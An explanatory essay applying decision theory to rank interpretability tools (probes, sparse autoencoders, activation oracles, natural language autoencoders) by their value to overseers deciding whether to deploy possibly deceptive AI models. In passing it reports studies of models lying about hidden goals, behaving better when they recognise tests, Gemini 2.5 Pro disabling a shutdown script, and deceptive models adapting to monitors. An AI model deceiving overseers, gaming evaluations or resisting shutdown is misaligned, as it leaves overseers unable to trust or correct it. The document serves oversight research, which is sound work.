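# Ranking interpretability tools by the value of information they give overseers

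## What does an interpretability tool tell an overseer?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A large language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. Interpretability tools convert activations into something a person can use, such as a score or a short description, and some tools also change the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions that Google has added one kind of tool, the probe, to its production Gemini systems.

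An *overseer* is the person, team or automated system that must act on the evidence about an AI model. Overseers have limited time and money, so it matters which tools improve their choices most. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to measure that improvement and perhaps to rank the tools by it. The measurement starts from a *decision problem*, which consists of a set of states (the unknown facts the right choice depends on), a prior (the probability of each state before any tool is used), a set of actions, and a payoff for each action in each state.

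### Three decisions

| Decision | States | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy or hold a model | The model is deceptive, or it is honest | Deploy; hold | +10 for deploying an honest model, −40 for deploying a deceptive one, 0 for holding |
| Flag or pass a response | The response is deceptive, or it is truthful | Flag for review; pass | The cost of a review for every flag; the harm done by every deceptive response that passes |
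| Choose what to investigate next | The model has one of several suspected flaws, or none | Pursue one suspicion; stop | A gain if the suspicion is right, minus the staff time |

The numbers in the first row are hypothetical. Suppose the overseer also puts the prior probability of deception at 10%. Deploying then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, compared with 0 for holding, so without further evidence the overseer deploys. Holding becomes the better choice once the probability of deception passes the *decision threshold* of 20%, where the two options have equal expected payoffs because 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40.

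The benefit or harm of flagging a response depends on what happens next. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a training method, SOLiD, in which a lie detector sends suspect responses to more discerning and more expensive reviewers. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. A variant called SOLiD-Defer penalises every flagged response, so a false alarm penalises a truthful answer and distorts the training data.

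*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a simplified case of choosing what to investigate. A fault in the training data has made a model sycophantic, and the researcher must name the fault. The payoff is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. Choosing what to investigate is the decision that fits this format least well, because an auditor may not know which flaws to list, and the important flaw may be one that nobody has thought of.

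### What the tools put in front of the overseer

The baseline for every tool is reading the model's replies and, where there is any, its written-out reasoning. Reading these takes little effort, but the same words can be true from one model and false from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on test models with a planted behaviour, meaning a known flaw that researchers deliberately train into a model. Two of these models denied having a particular hidden goal, and one of them was lying. Without the written-out reasoning, their transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which model was lying.

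A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as truthful and deceptive replies. The overseer gets one number per reply, or just an alarm when the number passes a threshold. On the two models with identical denials, a probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks activations into many features, and a person or another model describes each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. The overseer gets a list of the features most active on a given reply, with a short description of each, and has to judge what the list implies. The features can also leave gaps in coverage that are hard to predict.

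An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question, then answers in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) describes a model trained to hint at a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. An oracle named the word when given that model's activations and a direct question.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in text without the overseer having to ask a question. One copy of the model turns the activation into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards text that makes the rebuilding accurate (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The overseer gets several short paragraphs for each activation. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail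 an engineer, declined, and wrote nothing about suspecting a test. The NLA's text for the same transcript included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An NLA can also invent details, so Anthropic reads its output for recurring themes and looks for confirmation by other methods. An NLA produces hundreds of tokens (word fragments) per activation, so overseers can't use it to read every step of a long transcript.

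### From output to probability

A number, a list, an answer and a page of prose look hard to compare. Decision theory sets their form aside and treats each as a *signal*, a random output whose chances depend on the state. A *likelihood table* records the probability of each signal in each state. (Statisticians call it an experiment, economists an information structure.) Take two imaginary tools for the deployment decision, each of which either raises an alarm or does not:

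| | Alarm if the model is deceptive | Alarm if the model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% | 30% |
| Tool B | 70% | 10% |

Bayes' rule combines a row of this table with the prior to give the *posterior*, the probability of a state after seeing the signal. For an alarm from Tool A:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.36} = 0.25$$

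If 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, Tool A raises an alarm on 90 of them and on 270 of the 900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 360 alarms, or 25%, are correct. That is still above the 20% threshold, so an overseer who sees an alarm should hold the model. Without an alarm, the probability that the model is deceptive falls to 10 in 640, about 1.6%, and the overseer deploys it. The same calculation for Tool B gives about 44% after an alarm and 3.6% without one.

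To fill in such a table for a real probe, researchers run the probe on cases whose state they already know, fix a threshold and count the alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained their 94% and 3% this way.

Prose needs an extra step, which is sorting it into a manageable number of kinds. The simplest way is to ask a closed question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an activation oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. In one version, they forced the oracle's next word to be one of those two. They also asked the question with the options in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the last one. Guo and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to group similar explanations. Without grouping, almost every explanation occurs only once, so each one points to a single known state and an ideal reasoner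 looks infallible on the data at hand.

Two difficulties are specific to oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites another team's finding that about half of the free-text answers in a set of safety tasks were too generic to check, so a fair likelihood table needs a column for useless answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the other difficulty, that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Its table could then look excellent even though the overseer would have learned as much by reading the transcript.

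Sometimes nobody knows the true state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether Claude thought a given transcript was a test, so they checked that their measure was higher on test transcripts than on real traffic and that it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something, but it doesn't provide the entries for the table.

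Even a well-measured table applies only to cases like those it was measured on. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. They used a curated collection of prompts to set one detector's threshold so that it should flag 5% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the detector flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

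### Why the usual scores do not measure this

Research papers rarely report how much a tool improves a decision. The standard metric for detectors is the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more good ones. The ROC curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases flagged as the threshold varies. The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

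Tools A and B both have an AUROC of 0.8 (each tool's curve is a single point joined by straight lines to the corners of the plot). If the loss from deploying a deceptive model is 20 instead of 40, the decision threshold rises to one third. An alarm from Tool A then no longer stops the deployment, because the probability of deception after the alarm is only 25%. An alarm from Tool B still does, because that probability is 44%. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because its calculation leaves out the payoffs.

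A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false claims in the reports that AI agents give their users. Its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs; at 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. These rates apply to each turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. Even at the 1% setting, about 15% of honest runs of that length would trigger a false alarm if false alarms were independent across turns.

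The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the bad state is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defence against fraudulent calls that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate calls. If 1% of 100,000 calls are attacks, it stops 900 of them and disrupts 990 legitimate calls, so fewer than half of its interventions are correct. At other base rates, the share of correct interventions varies by more than a factor of ten while the AUROC stays the same.

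The AUROC is still a useful statistic. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, chose it to measure how well a model's internals separate truth from lies in general, and they acknowledge that a working lie detector needs strict limits on false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues would keep it as a secondary measure, alongside the detection rate at a stated low false-alarm rate.

Researchers often evaluate tools that explain rather than detect by asking users how clear or helpful the output was. But a clear explanation may leave the reader no better informed about the state. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Most of those studies were not about AI oversight, but they are a reason to doubt that user ratings show whether a tool improves decisions.

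Faithfulness scores measure how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, but a faithful explanation may not help an overseer. For example, a feature list might accurately show that a reply concerns chemistry and is in French. If deceptive and honest models produce that list equally often, seeing it shouldn't change the overseer's estimate of the probability that the model is deceptive. An inaccurate explanation can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA might name a king who appears nowhere in the input while correctly identifying the dynasty under discussion, which is all an overseer needs to know for some decisions.

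### How the question arose

The error left over when an SAE reconstructs the original activations, a measure related to faithfulness, helped start the current debate. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and tracked progress by how small this error was for a given number of active features. The error fell, but that didn't show the team what SAEs were good for. The team learned far more by trying them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs did better at finding things nobody was looking for.

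As a remedy, the post proposes tying each project to a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that matters for safety, and to a "proxy task", a test on today's models that gives objective feedback on progress towards that goal. In its leading example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in certain tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted the activation pattern associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Those two results give very different information to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat this simple method. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the team's leader, uses the same example.

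Sometimes the proxy task needs no interpretability tool. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected a conflict between finishing its maths problems and allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

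A commenter on the post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have done so. The team partly accepts this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but they want some of the field to continue doing it.

Jessica Hullman replied in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. Hullman also wants practical tests but thinks "concrete task" is still too loose, and that decision theory has long had an exact definition. For instance, detecting whether a model learned from toxic comments could mean a dozen different tasks. Hullman's version has two states (toxic training data or not), two actions (flag or not), and a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The auditor sees the prompt, the model's continuation and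 the top few SAE features. The task also specifies the joint probability of these signals and the states, which gives both the prior and the likelihoods.

Once all of that is specified, researchers can calculate how well an ideal user of the signal would do. This makes it easier to diagnose a poor result, which may occur because the signal carries little information, the task leaves little room for improvement, or people misread what they see. Hullman adds that many user studies grade participants by a different scoring rule from the one they were given, or give them no rule at all before grading them.

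This fills a gap in the DeepMind proposal, which asks for objective tasks without a way to work out the best score that a tool's output allows. But as Hullman concedes, the formalism doesn't determine which decision to score, so the proposal's insistence on a North Star is still useful. Scoring by accuracy, as in the toxic-comment example, treats both kinds of error as equally bad and so puts the decision threshold at 50%. For the overseer with a 10% prior, Tool A's alarm raises the probability to 25% and Tool B's raises it to 44%. Under accuracy scoring, neither alarm would change the verdict, and both tools would look worthless.

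## What is a tool's output worth for one decision?

The *value of information* is how much the overseer's expected payoff rises when they can choose an action after seeing a signal instead of before. A signal can raise that payoff only by changing what the overseer does, which is why neither tool had any value under accuracy scoring.

Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the standard formulas for the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), where he argued that how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to act depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

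### Two costs and a threshold

The calculation is easier with losses than with payoffs. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the opportunity loss of an action as the payoff of the best action in the true state minus the payoff of the action taken. With the earlier payoffs, holding an honest model loses 10, deploying a deceptive one loses 40, and the best action in each state loses 0. Minimising expected loss leads to the same choice as maximising expected payoff, because the two add up to the same total for every action.

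From here on, the running example uses new likelihood tables for both tools and raises the loss from deploying a deceptive model to 100. The loss from holding back a safe (non-deceptive) model is still 10, and the prior probability of deception is still 0.10.

| Loss | Model is deceptive | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 10 |

If the probability of deception is $p$, deploying has an expected loss of $100p$ and holding has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$. Setting the two equal gives the decision threshold $p^*$:

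$$100p^* = 10(1-p^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{10}{110} \approx 0.091$$

The overseer should hold above 9.1% and deploy below it. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write the same threshold as $1/(r+1)$ and credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who devised it for medical treatment. Here $r$ is the loss from failing to act when action was right, divided by the loss from acting needlessly. Holding is the protective action here, so $r$ is 100/10, or 10.

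The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Doubling both costs leaves it unchanged but doubles the value of every tool. A low threshold also means that the overseer will often act on the less likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, the overseer with a 10% prior should hold a model that is 90% likely to be safe.

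Few overseers could defend a figure of exactly 100 for the harm of deploying a deceptive model. Nixon and colleagues avoid this kind of problem by starting from the probability $p$ and solving for the ratio $r$. Action is right whenever $r$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which is 9 at a 10% prior. The overseer then only has to judge whether deploying a deceptive model is more than nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, which is much easier than putting a figure on the harm.

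### The ceiling

Without a tool, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from deploying and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from holding, so the overseer holds. A perfect tool would always reveal the true state, so the overseer would always choose correctly and the expected loss would fall to 0. The *value of perfect information* is therefore 9.

No real tool, however sophisticated, can be worth more than this for the decision. This ceiling is easy to calculate because it requires only the prior and the losses. Guo and colleagues recommend a similar check before testing an explanation on people, to see whether the task leaves enough room for improvement.

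In this example, an overseer who holds back every model never deploys a deceptive one, but out of 1,000 models also holds back 900 safe ones, at a loss of 10 each. The average loss of 9 per model therefore comes entirely from safe models. A tool is useful here because it lets the overseer release some of those 900.

### What Tools A and B are worth

For a signal $Z$ with possible readings $z$, a state $S$ and a loss $L(a,S)$ for each action $a$, the value of information is

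$$V(Z) = \min_a E[L(a,S)] \;-\; \sum_z P(z)\,\min_a E[L(a,S)\mid z]$$

A tool's output is worth the expected loss of the best action without it, minus the expected loss when the overseer chooses the best action for each possible output. The second loss is an average over the possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this difference the expected value of sample information.

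Tool A raises an alarm on 80% of deceptive models and on 10% of safe ones. An alarm therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17, and no alarm has a probability of 0.83. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors:

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47 \qquad P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{no alarm}) = \frac{0.02}{0.83} \approx 0.024$$

The 9.1% threshold lies between these two probabilities, so the overseer holds the model after an alarm and deploys it otherwise. The overseer holds a safe model with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a loss of 10, which adds 0.9 to the expected loss. The overseer deploys a deceptive model with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for a loss of 100, which adds 2. Tool A therefore reduces the expected loss from 9 to 2.9, so it is worth 6.1.

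Tool B raises an alarm on 95% of deceptive models and on 40% of safe ones. The same steps give it a value of 4.9:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the model is deceptive | 80% | 95% |
| Alarm if the model is safe | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of an alarm | 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 | 0.095 + 0.36 = 0.455 |
| Probability of deception after an alarm | 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47% | 0.095 / 0.455 ≈ 21% |
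| Probability of deception after no alarm | 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4% | 0.005 / 0.545 ≈ 0.9% |
| Expected loss from holding safe models | 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 | 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 |
| Expected loss from deploying deceptive models | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 |
| Total expected loss | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Value of information | 9 − 2.9 = 6.1 | 9 − 4.1 = 4.9 |

In 1,000 models, Tool B catches 15 more deceptive ones than Tool A, which reduces the total loss by 1,500. It also leads the overseer to hold back 270 more safe ones, which adds 2,700 to the loss. The net increase of 1,200 is the gap of 1.2 per model in the table. Tool A is better with these values, but Tool B is better when the loss from missing a deceptive model is high enough.

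### Striking findings and dull ones

An alarm from Tool A raises the probability of deception from 10% to 47%. The overseer would hold the model with or without the alarm, so it doesn't change the decision.

When there is no alarm, the probability drops from 10% to 2.4%. This is a smaller shift than an alarm causes, but it makes the overseer switch from holding to deploying. Holding would then have an expected loss of about 9.76, compared with about 2.41 for deploying, so this reading is worth about 7.35. It occurs 83% of the time, and 0.83 × 7.35 is about 6.1, which is the tool's entire value. With a prior of 5%, the overseer would deploy by default, and all of Tool A's value would come from its alarms instead.

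This holds in general. Let $a_0$ be the best action before the signal. Averaging its expected loss over all the readings gives back its expected loss without the signal, so the formula for the value of information can be rewritten as

$$V(Z) = \sum_z P(z)\Big(E[L(a_0,S)\mid z] - \min_a E[L(a,S)\mid z]\Big)$$

Each bracket is what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the conditional value of the reading, meaning the loss the overseer avoids by switching from $a_0$ to the best action given $z$. If $a_0$ is still the best action after a reading, the bracket for that reading is 0. If $a_0$ is still the best action after every reading, the signal has no value.

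No bracket can be negative either, because the minimum loss over all actions cannot exceed the loss from any one of them. So free information never has negative value for a single ideal decision-maker. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that the decision-maker can always ignore the signal and take the baseline action. Real users sometimes misread a signal and end up worse off, which the theorem does not rule out.

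The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle Good was answering. A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should bet on a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected payoff, provided the evidence is free. Savage had proved the result in 1954, Ramsey had proved a version in a note that stayed unpublished for decades, and Hosiasson had made a closely related argument in 1931.

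Whether a finding can change the action depends on the organisation as well as on the probabilities. If a company will launch on a fixed date whatever an audit finds, the audit has no value for the release decision, however good the tools are. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, similarly prove that a finding is worth nothing for repairs exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. This happens when engineers have no capacity for repairs, and also when repairs are free and unlimited, since the engineers would then fix everything regardless. If there are two suspected faults and time to fix only one, the value of knowing which is worse is the difference between them.

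Their case is an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored its recordings about every two weeks from March to August 2026, but only three releases changed its behaviour in production in that time, and none came between 12 April and 16 July. A worrying score in May could affect production only by influencing the July releases. It might have been valuable for that, but scoring more often would not have brought a fix sooner unless the company was also prepared to release sooner.

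### How the value moves with the prior

The overseer's prior of 10% favors both tools because it is close to the 9.1% threshold. For any prior $p$, an overseer who follows Tool A has an expected loss of $20p + (1-p)$, and one who follows Tool B has an expected loss of $5p + 4(1-p)$. Subtracting these losses from the expected loss of the best action without a tool gives the values below. If the result is negative, the overseer does better to ignore the tool, so its value is 0.

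| Prior probability of deception | Best action without a tool | Perfect information | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Deploy | 5.0 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 10% | Hold | 9.0 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 20% | Hold | 8.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 40% | Hold | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 60% | Hold | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

All three values peak at the threshold, where the overseer has least reason to prefer either action. Tool A has some value for priors between about 1.2% and 31%, and Tool B for priors between about 4% and 55%. Outside its range, a tool cannot move the probability across the threshold. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a medical version, in which doctors neither test nor treat below one probability of disease and treat without further tests above a higher one.

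In the 1% row, an alarm from Tool A has no value to the overseer, even though it raises the probability of deception more than sevenfold, from 1% to 7.5%. That is still below the 9.1% threshold, so the overseer deploys the model with or without the alarm. The signal is informative by Claude Shannon's measure, mutual information, because it shifts the probabilities. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that mutual information is itself a value of information, but for one particular decision problem. An overseer with only two actions faces a different problem.

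At a prior of 40%, by contrast, the absence of an alarm from Tool A lowers the probability of deception only to about 13%, which is still too high to justify deployment. Tool B misses fewer deceptive models, so the absence of an alarm from it is stronger evidence of safety and lowers the probability to about 5%. This is why Tool B becomes more valuable than Tool A once the prior passes one in six. A team that publishes a value for its tool without stating the prior omits information that can change the ranking.

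The prior is also hard to know, because nobody has a reliable count of how many frontier models are deceptive. A table or curve showing a detector's value across the plausible range of priors is therefore more informative than a single figure.

### Paying for the tool

These values do not account for the cost of running the tool. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the expected cost of obtaining the signal and call the result the expected net gain of sampling. Suppose a run of Tool A costs 2 and a run of Tool B costs 0.5. At the 10% prior, the net values are 4.1 and 4.4, so Tool B is the better choice even though its output is worth less. The cost also narrows the range of priors for which a tool is worth running, which for Tool A at a cost of 2 is about 3.7% to 24%.

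The subtraction makes sense only if the losses and the resources spent on the tool are measured in the same unit, which need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest asking how much of one thing the decision-maker would give up for another. If a team would spend 20 staff-days to avoid holding back one safe model, a loss of 10 corresponds to 20 days, and Tool A's 6.1 is worth about 12 days of work. An audit with Tool A that takes one person three weeks would then not be worth doing for this decision alone.

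The same framework limits how much further evidence can be worth. Before the overseer uses any tool, that limit is 9. Once the overseer commits to Tool A, the remaining expected loss is 2.9, so nothing added to it, including Tool B, can be worth more than that.

### When free information can hurt

Free information is guaranteed not to hurt a single decision-maker who has definite probabilities and faces a state that doesn't react to being observed. All three conditions can fail in AI oversight.

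An overseer may be willing to say only that the probability of deception is between 2% and 20%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible theories of how people with such imprecise beliefs should choose, Good's theorem does not extend to them. Tool A has positive value at every prior in that range. But the best action without the tool changes from deploying to holding partway through the range, and the theorem gives no guarantee to an overseer who won't settle on one prior.

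Other parties may also react to the tool. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games between an attacker and a defender in which a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent, but that commitment isn't credible because the AI has an incentive to disclose the state once it knows it. An overseer may face a similar game with a deceptive model that knows about a monitoring tool and can adapt to it. The tool's likelihood table could then change as the model adapts.

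A third complication arises even when the theorem holds. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies an ideal decision-maker who receives AI advice and can then spend resources on further checks. The advice can lower the quality of the final decision because the decision-maker may respond by skipping checks that would have caught an error.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the overseer can also order a manual audit that always finds the truth and costs 4. Without a tool, auditing every model is better than holding every model, since 4 is less than 9, and no deceptive model gets through. Now suppose the overseer also gets Tool A for free. After an alarm, holding would have an expected loss of about 5.3, so the overseer still orders the audit. Without an alarm, deploying has an expected loss of only 2.4, so the overseer skips the audit. The expected total of losses and audit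 costs falls from 4 to 2.68, as the theorem requires. But out of every 1,000 models, the overseer now deploys 20 deceptive ones, up from zero.

That may not be an improvement if the overseer's losses leave out some of the harm. If the public bears part of the harm from a deceptive model while the company pays for all the audits, a free tool can benefit the company and harm everyone else. *Does AI Help or Harm?* similarly warns that making advice easier to interpret can reduce valuable checking. It recommends that audits of AI advice record how much follow-up testing and verification people do, as well as their final decisions.

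## When is one tool better for every decision?

Tool A is worth more than Tool B at a 10% prior and less at a 20% prior, so an overseer who is unsure of the prior may not know which to use. In some other pairs, one tool is at least as valuable as the other in every decision problem, so an overseer can choose it without settling on a prior, a list of actions or any payoffs. This ranking of signals is called the *Blackwell order*, after the statistician David Blackwell.

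There are infinitely many decision problems, so we can't compare two tools on each one. Blackwell's theorem lets us compare their likelihood tables instead. One tool is at least as useful as the other for every decision if and only if someone could use its output to generate output with the other's likelihood table, without looking at the AI model.

### A summary of Tool A

Suppose the overseer sees Tool A's output only through an automated summariser, which passes on a random three quarters of the alarms and otherwise reports "no alarm". The overseer now sees an alarm for 0.75 × 80% = 60% of deceptive models and 0.75 × 10% = 7.5% of safe ones.

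The summary is a *garbling* of Tool A, meaning a signal that someone can produce from another by adding noise or dropping detail, without looking at the state. A garbling matrix describes the process. It has a row for each reading of the original signal and a column for each reading of the new one, and each row contains probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying Tool A's likelihood table by the summariser's matrix gives the likelihood table of the summary:

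$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Tool A}}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{summariser}}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.075&0.925\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{summary}}
$$

In the two likelihood tables, the top row is for deceptive models, the bottom row is for safe ones, and the left column is for alarms.

At the 10% prior, an alarm in the summary still raises the probability of deception to 47%, because the summariser drops the same share of correct and false alarms. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than it is in Tool A's own output. It lowers the probability to 0.04/0.8725, or about 4.6%, compared with 2.4% for Tool A. Both figures are below the 9.1% threshold, so the overseer still deploys. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.075 × 10 = 0.675 from holding safe models plus 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 from deploying deceptive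 ones, or 4.675 in total. The summary is therefore worth 9 − 4.675 = 4.325, compared with 6.1 for Tool A.

In 1,000 models, the summariser hides 20 correct alarms, which adds 2,000 to the loss, and 22.5 false alarms, which subtracts 225. Dividing the net increase of 1,775 by 1,000 gives the gap of 1.775 per model.

Nobody can reverse the process. To rebuild Tool A's table, someone would have to announce an alarm with probability $a$ after an alarm in the summary and with probability $b$ otherwise, so that

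$$0.6a + 0.4b = 0.8 \qquad 0.075a + 0.925b = 0.1$$

The only solution is $a = 4/3$ and $b = 0$, and 4/3 is not a probability.

### The theorem

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two signals about the same finite set of states, with likelihood tables $P$ and $Q$. Blackwell's theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent, so that if any one of them is true, they all are:

1. Value: in every decision problem, $X$ is worth at least as much as $Y$.
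2. Garbling: some garbling matrix $M$ turns $X$ into $Y$, so that $PM = Q$.
3. Spread: at every prior, the posteriors from $X$ are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors from $Y$. In other words, adding random changes that average zero to the posteriors from $Y$ can reproduce the distribution of posteriors from $X$.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) showed that the garbling condition always implies the value condition, but he could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for any finite number of states, provided that the signals have finitely many readings. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof that also covers signals with infinitely many readings.

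It is easy to see why a garbling can't be more valuable than the original. Suppose one overseer has $X$, and a colleague has $Y$ and a strategy that takes action $a_k$ after reading $k$. When $X$ shows reading $j$, the first overseer can draw a reading of $Y$ at random, using the probabilities in row $j$ of $M$, and do what the colleague would do. With $u(a,s_i)$ as the payoff of action $a$ in state $s_i$, the expected payoff in that state is

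$$\sum_j P_{ij} \sum_k M_{jk}\, u(a_k, s_i) = \sum_k Q_{ik}\, u(a_k, s_i)$$

which is exactly what the colleague gets. The best use of $X$ must do at least as well as this imitation. An overseer with Tool A, for example, could ignore a quarter of its alarms at random and have the same expected loss as someone with the summary, 4.675. Acting on every alarm reduces the loss to 2.9.

The hard part is to show that a garbling matrix must exist if $X$ is at least as valuable as $Y$ in every decision problem. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof based on one by de Oliveira. Liang assumes that no such matrix exists and constructs a decision problem in which $Y$ is more valuable.

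Consider all the tables $PM$ that someone could make from $X$. Averaging two garbling matrices gives another garbling matrix, so these tables form a convex set, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. By assumption, $Q$ is outside the set. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, then guarantees that there are weights $v_{ik}$, one for each state and each reading of $Y$, such that for every garbling matrix $M$

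$$\sum_{i,k} v_{ik}\, Q_{ik} > \sum_{i,k} v_{ik}\, (PM)_{ik}$$

These weights can serve as the payoffs of a guessing game. All states are equally likely, the overseer must name one of the readings of $Y$, and naming reading $k$ in state $i$ has payoff $v_{ik}$. An overseer who sees $Y$ can name the reading it shows, and the expected payoff is then the left-hand side divided by the number of states. Any strategy based on $X$ corresponds to a matrix $M$, so its expected payoff is the right-hand side divided by the same number, which is less. $Y$ is therefore more valuable than $X$ in this game.

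*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) reaches the same conclusion using a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the losses and the other chooses the garbling matrix. In equilibrium, a single matrix works against every choice of losses.

The guessing game may not resemble any decision an overseer would face. The Blackwell order is a very demanding standard because one contrived decision problem is enough to prevent a ranking between two tools.

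### Why the prior drops out

The garbling condition doesn't include a prior, even though a tool's value depends heavily on one, because the prior affects expected losses only by multiplying the losses in each state. For example, an overseer with a 10% prior and losses of 100 and 10 has the same expected losses as one with a 50% prior and losses of 20 and 18, because 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 × 20 and 0.9 × 10 = 0.5 × 18. The two overseers should therefore make the same choices.

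Any decision problem at one prior can be rewritten this way as a decision problem at another. So if $X$ is at least as valuable as $Y$ in every decision problem at a single prior, it is at least as valuable at every other prior. The QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that the only requirement is for the single prior to give every state a positive probability.

The size of the advantage still depends on the prior. At a 1% prior, Tool A and its summary are both worth 0.

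### Why spread-out posteriors help

In the running example, the summary shows no alarm for 872.5 of every 1,000 models. Tool A raised no alarm for 830 of these, and their probability of deception is 2.4%. For the other 42.5, Tool A raised an alarm that the summariser dropped, and the probability is 47%. The summary's figure of 4.6% is the average over both groups. Tool A's own output distinguishes the two groups, so the overseer can deploy the 830 and hold the 42.5.

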